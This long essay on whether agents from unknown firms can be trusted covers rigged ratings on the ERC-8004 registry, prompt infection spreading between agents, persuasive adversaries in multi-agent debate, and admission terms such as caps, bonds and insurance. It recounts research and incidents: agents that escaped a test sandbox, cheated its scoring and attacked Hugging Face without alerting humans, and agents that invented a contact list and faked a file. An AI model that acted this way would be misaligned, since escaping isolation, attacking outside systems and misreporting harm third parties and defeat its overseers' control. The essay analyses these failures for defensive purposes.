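ERC-8004, a protocol for registering and rating agents on a blockchain, went live in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its registered owner or operator can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, the three blockchains with the most activity. The researchers also retrieved the files in which agents describe their services and collected records of payments that could have gone through x402, a payment protocol for agents.

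Most of the 173,473 registered agents were little more than reserved names. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with any rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings that cite neither a payment nor a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
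| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents that keep a rating without the flagged ones | 1,312 | 954 | 3,770 |

The last row adds up to 6,036 agents, or about 3.5% of all those registered. Even their ratings may not reflect real work, since hardly any rating in the registry points to a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses, so the others can't have paid through x402 for the services they rated.

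To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced who first funded each reviewer's account and grouped reviewers whose funds led back to the same source. A shared source doesn't prove a single owner, since a platform might set up accounts for unrelated customers, so the flagged shares could be too high. But the largest groups also behaved like automated campaigns, giving many agents the same few scores and the same labels. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

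Flagged ratings didn't always raise an agent's score. For agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by about nine on BNB Smart Chain.

Faking a score costs very little. The registry averages whatever ratings the reader selects, and it accepts almost any number as a rating. To move an agent with *n* ratings from an average of *m* to a target *t*, an attacker needs one rating of

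(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. If the registry accepted only ratings from 0 to 100, an attacker who wanted to raise the average of *n* ratings from *m* to *t* would need *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 85 would need two to reach 90, and the median agent with ratings on such a scale would need one. One rating cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base, where the median agent with traceable payments had received 70 cents.

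Even honest ratings would be hard to average, because some reviewers score out of five, others score out of 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. ERC-8004's designers meant outside services to handle scoring and filter out Sybil attacks, and they warn in the specification against averaging over all reviewers. The researchers found that the reviewer-reputation services this design relies on did not yet exist. They did not establish whether anyone had lost money by trusting a false score.

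### Easy jobs and inherited names

Genuine ratings can mislead when agents choose their own jobs. Suppose two agents each succeed at 99% of easy repairs and 70% of hard ones. After 100 jobs each, the agent that takes only easy repairs has an expected score of 100/102, or 0.98, while the one that takes only hard repairs has an expected score of 71/102, or 0.70. A customer with a hard repair who ranks them by score will pick the agent that has done only easy ones.

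Customers could reduce this error by recording what kind of job they are rating. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists features of tasks that matter in delegation, including how serious a failure would be, how easily anyone can check the result and whether its effects are reversible. Sending an email is irreversible, unlike drafting one, so a long record of drafts is little evidence about whether to let an agent send. Tomašev and colleagues advise using highly trusted agents for tasks whose results are hard to check. Ratings are also least reliable on those tasks, because a customer who hasn't noticed the flaw in a patch will rate the patch good.

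The agent behind a name can also change. If the fourth firm switches to a cheaper model that fails at half its jobs, its agent will still score above 0.9 after another 22 jobs, 11 of them failures. A saboteur can buy a good record. In ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell. A sale clears the address that receives the agent's payments, but the ratings are tied to the agent's ID number, which passes to the buyer.

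Someone who steals an agent's access key can also exploit its track record. Wiz found that Moltbook's database exposed the keys of all its agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that such a key is effectively the agent's proof of identity. One of the keys belonged to an agent with 502,223 karma points, and anyone who copied it could have posted under that agent's name. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

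Cairn's ratings have a three-day half-life, which limits how long an agent's new owner can benefit from old ratings, but bad ratings fade just as fast. In the simulations, when nobody used an agent that Cairn had flagged, its score drifted back towards neutral. Such agents then got work again and failed again before Cairn flagged them a second time.

### Reputation among language models

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) tested whether language models treat one another better when reputations matter. In their donation game, a donor decides how much to give a partner, who receives twice that amount. The donor knows how the partner has recently treated others, and the top earners' strategies influence the next generation of agents. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became generous over the generations, but groups of GPT-4o agents did not. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) adds that the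 cooperation depended on favourable starting conditions and that the experiment covered few models.

In RepuNet, the system described in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), reputations spread by gossip as well as direct experience. After an encounter, each agent judges how satisfied it is with the other's behaviour, decides whether to tell anyone, and uses the reputations it has stored to pick a listener. Agents then use these reputations to decide whom to stay connected to. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* objects that RepuNet relies on placing some altruistic agents in the group at the start, which nobody can count on among strangers.

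In the ALIGN system, self-interested agents exchange open-ended messages instead of scores. A message can include context that a score leaves out, for example that the newcomer repairs faults well but has twice asked for the release keys. This gossip still depends on an agent having noticed something. A saboteur that is waiting for one large betrayal gives its partners nothing to pass on, and an operator with 88 agents can have each of them start a rumour.

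### Repairs and their costs

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends that every rating refer to a settled payment or a confirmed task. It also recommends replacing the average rating with the median, which an attacker can control only by supplying about half of the ratings. Finally, it recommends making a score more expensive to change the more money it protects.

The three firms could apply the last idea by counting each past job as a fraction of the job ahead. For a release that puts $490,000 at risk, 98 repairs worth $100 each count as 0.02 of a good job, and the score is

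(0.02 + 1) / (0.02 + 2) ≈ 0.505,

barely better than a newcomer's. For another $100 repair, the same record still gives 0.99.

An operator can try to cheat this formula by hiring its own agent for $490,000 and giving it a good rating. If the marketplace keeps 2% of every payment, each fake job costs $9,800. The operator would need 48 of them to reach a score of 0.98, which would cost $470,400, so it would not do this for a flaw worth $50,000. But an honest agent would also need 48 successful jobs at those stakes before the firms would give it its first.

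An entry fee makes throwaway names expensive. If each name costs $100, an honest agent that does 1,000 jobs under one name pays ten cents a job, while a cheat that makes $60 before its customers expose it loses $40 on each name. But like the fee in the earlier example, this fee can shut out honest participants without stopping a saboteur who expects to gain $50,000.

Ratings could instead follow a verified principal, using the credentials discussed earlier. A principal's bad record would then carry over to its next agent, and 88 agents with one owner would count as one reviewer. The ERC-8004 researchers recommend capping influence per principal, and using shared funding as a sign of common ownership where nobody has verified the owners. Participants lose some privacy this way, and a determined cheat can still set up another company. Friedman and Resnick describe a more private version, in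 which an intermediary issues each person one pseudonym per market, encrypted so that the intermediary can't tell who holds which. Because nobody can get a second pseudonym, even an honest person can't leave an early mistake behind.

*AgentValve* limits the damage from false identities without identifying anyone. It uses a network of trust in which each link has a capacity. If honest participants extend a total of $5,000 in trust to the fourth firm's circle, the firm can create 1,000 agents that vouch for one another for millions of dollars, but the circle still has only $5,000 of trust from honest participants. However, an honest newcomer whom nobody knows would get no trust.

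Agents can also carry their own references, an approach that Trung Dong Huynh, Nicholas Jennings and Nigel Shadbolt (2006) called certified reputation. After each job, the agent asks the customer for a signed rating, which it shows to later customers. They can check the signature without searching for earlier partners or relying on a central registry. Huynh and colleagues recognised that an agent will present only its best references. An agent with 98 good jobs and 40 bad ones would score 99/140, or 0.71, on its full record, but 0.99 if it showed only the 98 good references. A marketplace could expose the gaps by numbering each agent's jobs in sequence, although this would bring back a central record. The firms would also need to know who the signers are, since friends of the operator could have written all 98.

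### Where a newcomer starts

Most of these repairs disadvantage honest agents without a record, and excluding such agents also harms the rating system. In one simulation by Chard and colleagues, agents chose partners at random, and Cairn caught every liar and accused no honest agent, scoring 1.00 on a measure that penalises both kinds of error. In another, agents dealt only with partners that had a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2. The measure fell to 0.07, because agents that did not qualify got no work and therefore no new ratings. An unrated newcomer has a confidence of zero, so it would get no work under this rule either.

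Somebody therefore has to take a chance on unrated agents. According to Tomašev and colleagues, an agent with a task can do it alone, give it to a subordinate agent whose abilities it knows, use an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new one. The customer who tries a new agent takes the risk, but everyone who later reads the rating benefits. A marketplace could spread that risk by reserving some small, reversible jobs for newcomers. Eighteen successful jobs would bring a newcomer's score to 0.95 for jobs of that kind. A newcomer could also offer a bond in place of a record.

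An agent's record from elsewhere is of limited use. For agents registered on more than one blockchain, the ERC-8004 study found no significant correlation between their scores on different chains.

### Whose record is it?

The 98 jobs could belong to the instance that is asking for admission, to all instances of its model, or to the fourth firm.

| Whose record | What it is good evidence of | How it can mislead |
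|---|---|---|
| The instance | How this configuration has worked lately | The operator can copy, change, sell or discard it |
| The model version | Competence, and faults that its copies share | Instructions and tools differ between instances |
| The principal | Whether someone with something to lose has kept agreements | Many good agents can hide one bad one |

A model version's track record grows fastest, because thousands of instances can add to it at once. But their results are less independent than those of thousands of people. If every copy has the same hidden weakness, a million ordinary jobs may never trigger it. A bad rating for the model would also penalize many users who had done nothing wrong, while the operator whose hostile instruction led to the rating could switch to another model.

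Deterrence has to target whoever chooses the agent's instructions and profits from them, usually the principal. But a principal can use its good reputation to get a bad agent admitted, and the developer of postmark-mcp was willing to risk a public record under his real name.

The three firms could therefore treat good and bad ratings differently. A serious breach by any of the fourth firm's agents would count against all of them, so the firm would gain nothing by replacing the instance responsible. For ordinary mistakes, the firms should compare failure rates, not totals, because an operator with thousands of agents will always have some that fail. Good ratings would count only for the same model version, with the same instructions and tools, on the same kind of job. The newcomer's 98 repairs would then be a good reason to give it another repair, but it would have no record for releasing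 new versions.

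## If every agent passes its checks, is the group safe?

Suppose the newcomer's credentials, test results and track record satisfy all three firms, and the firms' own agents would pass the same checks. Four approved agents now share the invoice library. Reid and colleagues warn that individually safe agents don't necessarily make a safe system, because some failures come from how agents affect one another. Testing each agent alone can't reveal these failures.

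Sometimes a group fails although every member does its job. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a renewable resource such as a fishery. Under neutral instructions, the agents usually depleted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. Reid and colleagues also cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate, so an inspector searching one station's software for a message about fixing prices would have found nothing. These algorithms were not language models, but inspectors of language-model agents face the same difficulty.

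### Harmless parts, harmful whole

Suppose one firm's agent relaxes a check on file names because the check rejects some old invoices. A week later, another firm's agent adds a feature that opens attachments by name. Each change is reasonable and passes review. Together, they let anyone who sends a suitably named invoice read private files on the recipient's server.

An attacker can also arrange such combinations on purpose. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studied an adversary who splits a harmful task into subtasks and gives each one to the model best suited to it. A capable model that refuses harmful requests does the difficult parts, which look innocent on their own, and a weaker model that seldom refuses does the easy but harmful parts. The researchers used this method to produce vulnerable code, explicit images, hacking scripts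 and manipulative tweets, and succeeded much more often than with either model alone.

For example, suppose a task has a difficult, harmless part and an easy, harmful part. A capable model completes the difficult part 90% of the time but always refuses the harmful part, so it never completes the task alone. A weaker model always does the harmful part but completes the difficult part only 5% of the time, so it succeeds alone 5% of the time. An adversary who gives the difficult part to the capable model and the harmful part to the weaker one succeeds 90% of the time.

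The capable model never produces anything harmful here, so a check of its outputs would find nothing wrong. Jones and colleagues conclude that testers should look beyond single models. Their models are now old, but the argument depends only on the two models differing in ability and in what they refuse. Making the well-behaved model more capable can help the adversary, because the model then completes more of the difficult parts.

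In the library project, the newcomer could ask one firm's agent to explain how releases get approved, ask another's to restructure the payment code, and then add the one harmful line on its own. The other two agents would have done nothing wrong. To notice the problem, someone has to compare the finished release with what the project was meant to produce. Reid and colleagues recommend checking a system's final output this way, in addition to checking each agent's contribution.

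### One persuasive member

Groups of agents may also settle questions, such as whether a patch is ready for release, by discussing them. In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) placed an adversary among the models and measured how often the group was right and how often the other models came to agree with the adversary.

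The adversary generally convinced the other agents, and the group's accuracy fell after every round. Adding agents raised accuracy slightly, but the attack still worked with more agents and more rounds. The paper attributes the attack's success mainly to the adversary's persuasiveness.

A calculation shows how an adversary can do more damage by persuading other agents than by voting. Suppose five agents decide by majority, and each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The adversary always votes for the wrong answer. In the last row, it also has a 20% chance of persuading each honest agent that was right to change its answer.

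| Group | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Five honest agents | 94% |
| Four honest agents and an adversary that only votes | 82% |
| Four honest agents and an adversary that also persuades | 55% |

If the persuasive adversary faces eight honest agents instead of four, the majority is right 68% of the time, compared with 98% if all nine were honest. If agents recorded their answers before seeing anyone else's, as Reid and colleagues suggest, the accuracy of the group of five would return to 82%. But the firms would lose the benefit of discussion, including the chance for one agent to point out a flaw the others had missed.

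The four honest agents in this example could have passed every honesty test. Such tests check whether an agent deceives others, but the group's safety also depends on whether others can deceive the agent. The benchmark *WOLF* (2025) measures both in Werewolf, a party game in which a few players secretly work against the rest and everyone discusses whom to vote out. Both the speaker and the other players label each statement as honest or deceptive, so researchers can compare the lies told with the lies noticed.

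In Werewolf, unlike in ordinary work, all the players know that someone is lying, and the rules reward lying. An agent that is suspicious in the game may therefore still accept a colleague's false test report. More capable models may also be harder to catch. *WOLF* cites a benchmark called MASK, in which larger models concealed lies more effectively but were not necessarily more honest.

### Instructions that spread

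An agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a fault report is dangerous even on its own. The instruction may also tell the agent to copy the same text into everything it writes, so the next agent to read its work receives the instruction too. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) demonstrated this attack and compared it to a computer virus. In its experiments, groups of agents were highly susceptible even when members didn't share all their messages.

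Lee and Tiwari proposed labelling text that comes from another agent, so that the receiving model doesn't mistake it for its user's words. Combined with existing safeguards, the labels greatly reduced the spread of malicious prompts between agents.

More recently, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents. The attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time. Four defences built into the system's design reduced the success rate to 4.2%.

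Whether 4.2% is low enough depends on the size of the group. As a simplification, suppose an infected agent writes once to every other agent, and each message infects its reader at the rates just given. In a group of six, each infected agent then infects an average of

5 × 0.312 ≈ 1.6

others without the defences and 5 × 0.042 ≈ 0.2 with them. An infection tends to grow when this number is above one and die out when it is below one. But if each agent writes to 24 others, the number is about one even with the defences. The published figures are success rates for a mixture of attacks, not infection rates per message, so 24 is not a real threshold. The calculation does show why a defence that works for six agents may fail for a larger group.

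Attackers already plant such instructions in public. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 injection attempts within 72 hours on Moltbook, the social network for agents, including 60 copies of a post from one source. The study counted attempts, many of which may have failed. Moltbook also had a flaw that let people change existing posts, so an agent could check a post, find it harmless and later read a hostile version.

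An infection that spreads between firms is hard to trace, because each firm may see only one odd message or unexpected request. Reid and colleagues recommend labelling each piece of data with its origin and keeping the label attached at every step. The three firms could then trace a suspicious instruction back to the fault report where it started, if the fourth firm's systems preserved the labels.

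### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to isolate agents from one another and from the internet. Agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared service. Some then reached the internet, and hundreds helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to.

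Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on their improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

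The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. METR describes one agent that declined to take part at all, and found none that tried to alert a human. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others, so the threat of failing individually might not have deterred them.

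The 90% figure doesn't measure how likely a typical agent is to join an attack if others do, because most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched never used the board, and those that did were already breaking the rules. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to participate when they had harder tasks and more time to reason, so peer influence was only part of the cause. The 22% of test tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

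The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They caught it making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report before publication, although METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed, apart from what the report notes.

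All the agents came from OpenAI, which had trained their models, given them their tasks and supplied the computers they ran on. About 95% of those in the attack ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The three firms could hardly get better evidence of where an agent came from than OpenAI had, yet OpenAI did not foresee what its agents would do together.

The agents' common origin may have helped them cooperate. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents, and that some agents had learned during training to use improvised channels. METR suggests that agents could understand one another's cryptic messages because they ran the same or similar models on similar tasks. An observer could have recognized this danger from a credential that correctly named the model only if they also knew how copies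 of that model behaved together.

Knowing the origin was still useful afterwards, because OpenAI could shut down the research model, restrict access to its weights and search its training records for the causes. Three firms facing misconduct by a stranger's agent would have to ask its operator or developer to take these steps.

The incident is much weaker evidence about agents from different firms. Such agents may have different training, and their principals may want them to report one another's misconduct. The agents in the incident also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In later experiments, OpenAI found that a product's usual software and standing instructions could make the models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. But a group from several firms is not necessarily safer. METR notes that other companies' agents have reportedly used improvised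 message boards too, and agents with different owners could still help one another cheat if they would all gain from it.

### Ten approvals from one model

Copies of a model can also fail together without exchanging a message. Suppose ten agents review every release of the library, and each misses 20% of planted flaws. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss a particular flaw is

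0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. If their errors are fully correlated, all ten miss the same flaws, and the chance is still 20%. The other nine reviews then add nothing to the first.

Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 10% of flaws are invisible to the model however often it looks, and each copy misses one in nine of the rest by chance. A single copy misses

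0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 20%

of all flaws, as before. Two copies together miss 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)², or about 11%, and ten copies miss 10%. Adding a hundred more copies would hardly help, but one reviewer on a different model, missing an independent 20% of flaws, would reduce the total from 10% to 2%.

A saboteur that knows which model reviews the releases can exploit these blind spots. It can run its own copy of the model and try hidden flaws until it finds one that the copy repeatedly misses. That flaw will probably get past all ten reviewers too.

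Different models are not fully independent either. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed only a third of the time on a question with four options. The reviewer on a different model would therefore probably catch fewer of the remaining flaws than the calculation suggests.

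Agents built on different models can also adopt one another's mistakes. In 2025, agents from several companies were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told them the list didn't exist.

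The three firms should therefore count the different models and sources of evidence behind the approvals, as well as the approvals themselves. Two reviewers who each run the patch give better evidence than ten who read the same summary of a test. The firms also need to know which model each reviewer uses. Reid and colleagues observe that outsiders usually can't see this unless the shared agreement requires participants to disclose it.

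### Testing the group together

The most direct remedy is to test all the agents together. Reid and colleagues recommend doing this in a closed environment that resembles the agents' real work, starting with few agents and few permitted actions. Testers can then introduce faults, for example by removing an agent, corrupting a message or making two tools return contradictory results, and see whether the group contains the fault or makes it worse. Firms that share an agreement can require one another to take part and provide a shared environment for the tests.

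The three firms could design such tests around the failures described above. They could secretly instruct one agent to argue for a bad patch and count how many others come to support it. They could hide a harmless sentence in a fault report that asks each reader to repeat it, and track how far it spreads. They could also assign a fault that nobody can repair, leave a forbidden shortcut available, and have one agent take it to see if the others follow.

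Each joint run counts as one result, however many agents take part, because the agents influence one another. If four agents complete 300 runs without a failure, the firms have 300 independent results, not 1,200. By the rule of three, the group may still fail in up to about 1% of such runs.

This result applies only to the group the firms tested. Suppose each run costs $5, so a 300-run test costs $1,500. If each of the four agents changes its model, instructions or tools six times a year, the group will change 24 times. Repeating the full test after each change would cost $36,000 a year, more than three times the $10,000 a good newcomer would save the firms.

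Larger groups are harder to test thoroughly. Ten agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and an eleventh agent raises the number to 2,036. The firms don't need to test every grouping, but the agents that work together on a given night may not be a group they tested.

Interpreting the results also costs money. METR estimates that its investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI in their six days, mostly because the transcripts were so long. A test of four agents would produce far less text, but its cost would still rise with the length of each run. Short runs are cheaper but may miss cooperation like that of the OpenAI agents, which developed over several days.

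Reid and colleagues add that agents adapt to one another and that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so testers have to repeat each scenario. Because this is expensive, existing methods mostly use simplified simulations that differ greatly from real work. Like tests of single agents, joint tests are better at finding accidents, easily deceived agents and spreading errors than at exposing an agent that waits for the right moment to commit sabotage.

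The firms could save money by matching the size of each test to the change. They might do the full 300 runs when a new agent joins or an existing one gains wider access, and 30 runs, costing $150, after a routine update. Thirty clean runs rule out only failures that occur more than about 10% of the time. The short test would probably reveal an update that badly disrupted the group's work, but it could easily miss one that made the agents follow a bad example once in 50 runs.

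## On what terms can an agent of unknown intentions be admitted?

The three firms have checked the newcomer's credentials, tested it and read its record, and they put the probability that it is good at only 95%. They require 98% before letting it release new versions, because a good agent would save them $10,000 and a planted flaw would cost them $490,000. They could look for a better test, or change the terms on which the agent joins so that 95% is enough.

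### What a cap gains and what it costs

If the firms can keep the possible loss to $90,000, the threshold falls to 90% and the newcomer qualifies. Admitting it then brings them an average of

0.95 × $10,000 − 0.05 × $90,000 = $5,000,

whereas admitting it without the cap would cost them $15,000 on average. The firms know no more about the agent than before.

They might do this by keeping the newcomer out of the module that handles bank details. But a good newcomer is less useful if it can't use that module. If the saving drops from $10,000 to $7,000, the average gain is only $2,150. If it drops to $4,000, the firms lose $700 on average and should refuse the agent. The cap is worth having only if a good newcomer still saves them at least $4,740.

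A cap on each action is not enough, because a limit of $90,000 per release allows $900,000 of damage over ten releases if nobody notices the early ones. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on an agent's speed, its rate of tool calls and its total consumption, though they admit that the numbers are hard to choose. The limit on the total also has to cover all agents with the same principal. Otherwise the fourth firm could send ten agents, each with its own allowance.

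### Narrow access and work that others can check

Some jobs need very little trust because the firms can check the result themselves. Tomašev and colleagues, in their framework for delegating work between agents, make this a condition of delegation. If nobody can verify a task's result precisely and at a reasonable cost, the delegating agent should keep splitting the task into smaller parts until each part suits an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

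For example, the firms could ask the newcomer for a single function that converts written dates to a standard format, then test it on 10,000 dates with known answers. Testing can catch ordinary mistakes but might miss a deliberate flaw that only one peculiar date triggers, so the firms would also run the function in an isolated process that can't open files or reach the internet. The most it could then do is return a wrong date. Tomašev and colleagues also propose granting access to sensitive systems only for the duration of a task.

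Checks can miss problems even in work that looks easy to verify. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can complete a task correctly and still hide a backdoor in the result. It can also put a prompt injection in its work to mislead an AI reviewer. The firms should therefore prefer checks by ordinary software, which doesn't take instructions from the text it examines.

Some work can't be split into parts with clear answers. If the firms want advice on redesigning the library, they can't test whether the advice is good. Drawing up contracts and checking results also costs money, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, routine tasks the cost can exceed the value of the work.

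Narrow access protects the firms' own agents as well. Reid and colleagues describe agents with a locked-down scope, such as a customer-service agent that gives standard answers or helps people choose from a catalogue. The firms could use such an agent to receive the newcomer's fault reports. It would copy them into a fixed form and have no power to change code, so there would be little that an instruction hidden in a report could make it do. It would also be less flexible, since it couldn't pursue a report that didn't fit the form.

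### Starting small

The firms could also begin with a small job and raise the stakes as the newcomer performs well. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who don't know each other's type. They set the stakes together, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. Watson's related paper *Starting Small and Commitment* shows that in the most efficient equilibria, the stakes generally start low and grow, good and bad partners separate quickly, and two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

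A simplified example shows why pessimism need not prevent cooperation. Suppose only half of all applicants are good. The firms, counting in thousands of dollars, start each one on a job where betrayal would cost them 1, and an agent that passes moves on to the work that saves them 10. If every bad agent betrays them on the small job, the average result is

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5.

Giving applicants the larger job immediately would have lost the firms 240 on average. Starting with the small job lets them admit agents that are only about 9% likely to be good, rather than requiring 98%.

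This depends heavily on bad agents revealing themselves early. If just 2% of them wait until the larger job to betray, when the loss is 490, the average result falls to about −0.4.

Whether a mimic waits depends on its patience and on how fast the stakes grow. Write *δ* for what a dollar gained next month is worth to it today, and suppose that it can steal whatever is at stake and cares about nothing else. It strikes now, at stake *s*, instead of next month, at stake *s*′, if

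*s* > *δs*′.

An impatient mimic with *δ* = 0.8 strikes at once if the stakes grow by less than 25% a month. The firms could therefore raise them by 20% a month, from $1,000 to $490,000 in 34 months. A patient mimic with *δ* = 0.99 strikes at once only if the stakes grow by about 1% a month or less, and the same increase would then take about 52 years. If honest work pays the mimic in the meantime, it has even more reason to wait.

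A gradual start therefore removes careless agents and impatient cheats but leaves the patient saboteur in place, with more access than before.

Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) studied the same problem on a smaller scale in an experiment with people. In *Starting Small*, pairs played the prisoner's dilemma twice and chose how to divide the stakes between the two rounds. They argue that starting small promotes cooperation if the stakes are larger in the second round, but not much larger. This fits the calculation, since a big jump gives a cheat a reason to behave well in the first round. Their theory also assumes that some people want to do the right thing as long as the other player probably will too, which may not hold for agents built on language models.

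A first job can also be too small. *A mechanistic model of trust based on neural information processing* (2024), which is about human trust, notes that accepting too little vulnerability limits what a person can learn about a partner. If an agent would gain nothing by betraying the firms on a $5 job, they learn little about its intentions when it behaves well.

Small jobs are better evidence of ability than of intentions, because an incompetent agent can't choose to do well. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) studies buyers who place a trial order with an unfamiliar supplier in a developing country to learn whether it can handle a large project. The three firms can use small jobs in the same way. But to protect against sabotage, they need a limit on the stakes that stays in place however well the agent has behaved.

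### Bonds

A bond is money or another asset that the newcomer's side forfeits if it breaks the rules. Suppose cheating gains 60 and the firms catch a quarter of cheats. A bond *B* then costs a cheat *B*/4 on average, so to cancel the gain it must be at least

60 / 0.25 = 240.

If the firms catch half of all cheats, 120 is enough. If they catch one in 20, the bond has to be 1,200.

A bond can be only as large as honest operators are willing to post. In the earlier example, tying up 100 cost an operator 4 and admission was worth 20 to an honest operator, who would therefore post at most 500. If the firms catch fewer than 12% of cheats, the bond needed to deter cheating is above 500, and honest operators would stay away.

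False accusations make this worse. Tying up 240 in bonds costs an honest operator 9.6. If the firms wrongly take the bonds of one honest operator in 20, the expected cost rises by 12, for a total of 21.6, which is more than admission is worth.

A fixed bond may also become too small as an agent gets more work. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, point out that a good reputation attracts business and so increases the amount that an agent can steal. They model a stake proportional to the value the agent handles. For each dollar of business, let *θ* be the share that a cheat can take, *f* the fee for honest work, *k* the stake, and *a* the cost of tying up one dollar. Ignoring the cost of doing good work and of re-entering the market, cheating brings *θ* − *k* and honest work brings *f* − *ak*. The two are equal when

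*k* = (*θ* − *f*) / (1 − *a*).

If a cheat can take 80 cents of each dollar, the fee is 5 cents and tying up money costs 2%, the stake has to be about 77 cents. Tying up that stake costs an honest agent about 1.5 cents, nearly a third of its fee. The required stake would be lower if the calculation included the future business a cheat would lose, and higher if it allowed for some cheats escaping without forfeiting their stake. Gatta and colleagues suggest that a marketplace could offset the honest agent's cost by investing the staked money and paying the agent a return.

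An operator shouldn't be able to back ten jobs with the same deposit. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing agent economies, includes contract code that records a separate locked stake for each agent and each task.

### Whom does a bond deter?

A bond deters whoever would lose the money, which is normally the principal, because the agent owns nothing. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could instead deposit computing resources, such as hours on graphics processors, and forfeit them if they break a contract. But the operator pays for those resources, so the operator still bears the loss. The paper leaves the detailed design to future work.

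An agent might act more carefully if its instructions mention the bond, but this is not reliable. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others. And a hijacked agent follows someone who has posted no bond.

Plainly written rules may affect an agent more than money does. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets far less often when the rules more clearly prohibited it. The three firms should tell the newcomer exactly what it may not do. This takes almost no effort and could prevent some misconduct by a well-meaning agent, though it wouldn't stop a saboteur.

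A bond also gives an honest principal a reason to supervise its agent, but a bond large enough to deter theft can be too small to make supervision worthwhile. Suppose supervision costs 5 and reduces the chance that the agent causes serious harm from 5% to 1%. With a bond of 240 and a 25% chance that the firms discover the harm, supervision saves the principal an average of only 2.4 in forfeited money, so the principal doesn't supervise. If the firms discovered 60% of harm, supervision would save about 5.8 and be worth the cost.

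### Insurance

Insurance compensates the firms for a loss even when the principal can't pay. If the newcomer has a 5% chance of causing a loss of $90,000, the insurer must charge at least $4,500 plus its own costs. Unlike a certifier that disclaims responsibility, an insurer loses money when it misjudges an agent, so it has a reason to examine applicants carefully and charge risky ones more.

But a fully insured principal has less reason to supervise its agent, so insurers usually make the policyholder pay the first part of any loss. They may also refuse to cover deliberate sabotage by the policyholder, which is what worries the three firms most.

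Insurers also need losses to be mostly independent. An insurer that covers 1,000 such agents expects to pay about $4.5 million, and if the agents fail independently, the total won't vary much. If they all run the same model and fail together, the insurer has a 95% chance of paying nothing and a 5% chance of paying $90 million.

Tomašev and colleagues mention insurance mainly as protection for people, covering accidental leaks of private data and damage that other safeguards fail to prevent. They also propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains of delegation. At set points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. An agent that accepts liability can cover losses only up to the amount its principal can pay.

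### Terms that a mimic would refuse

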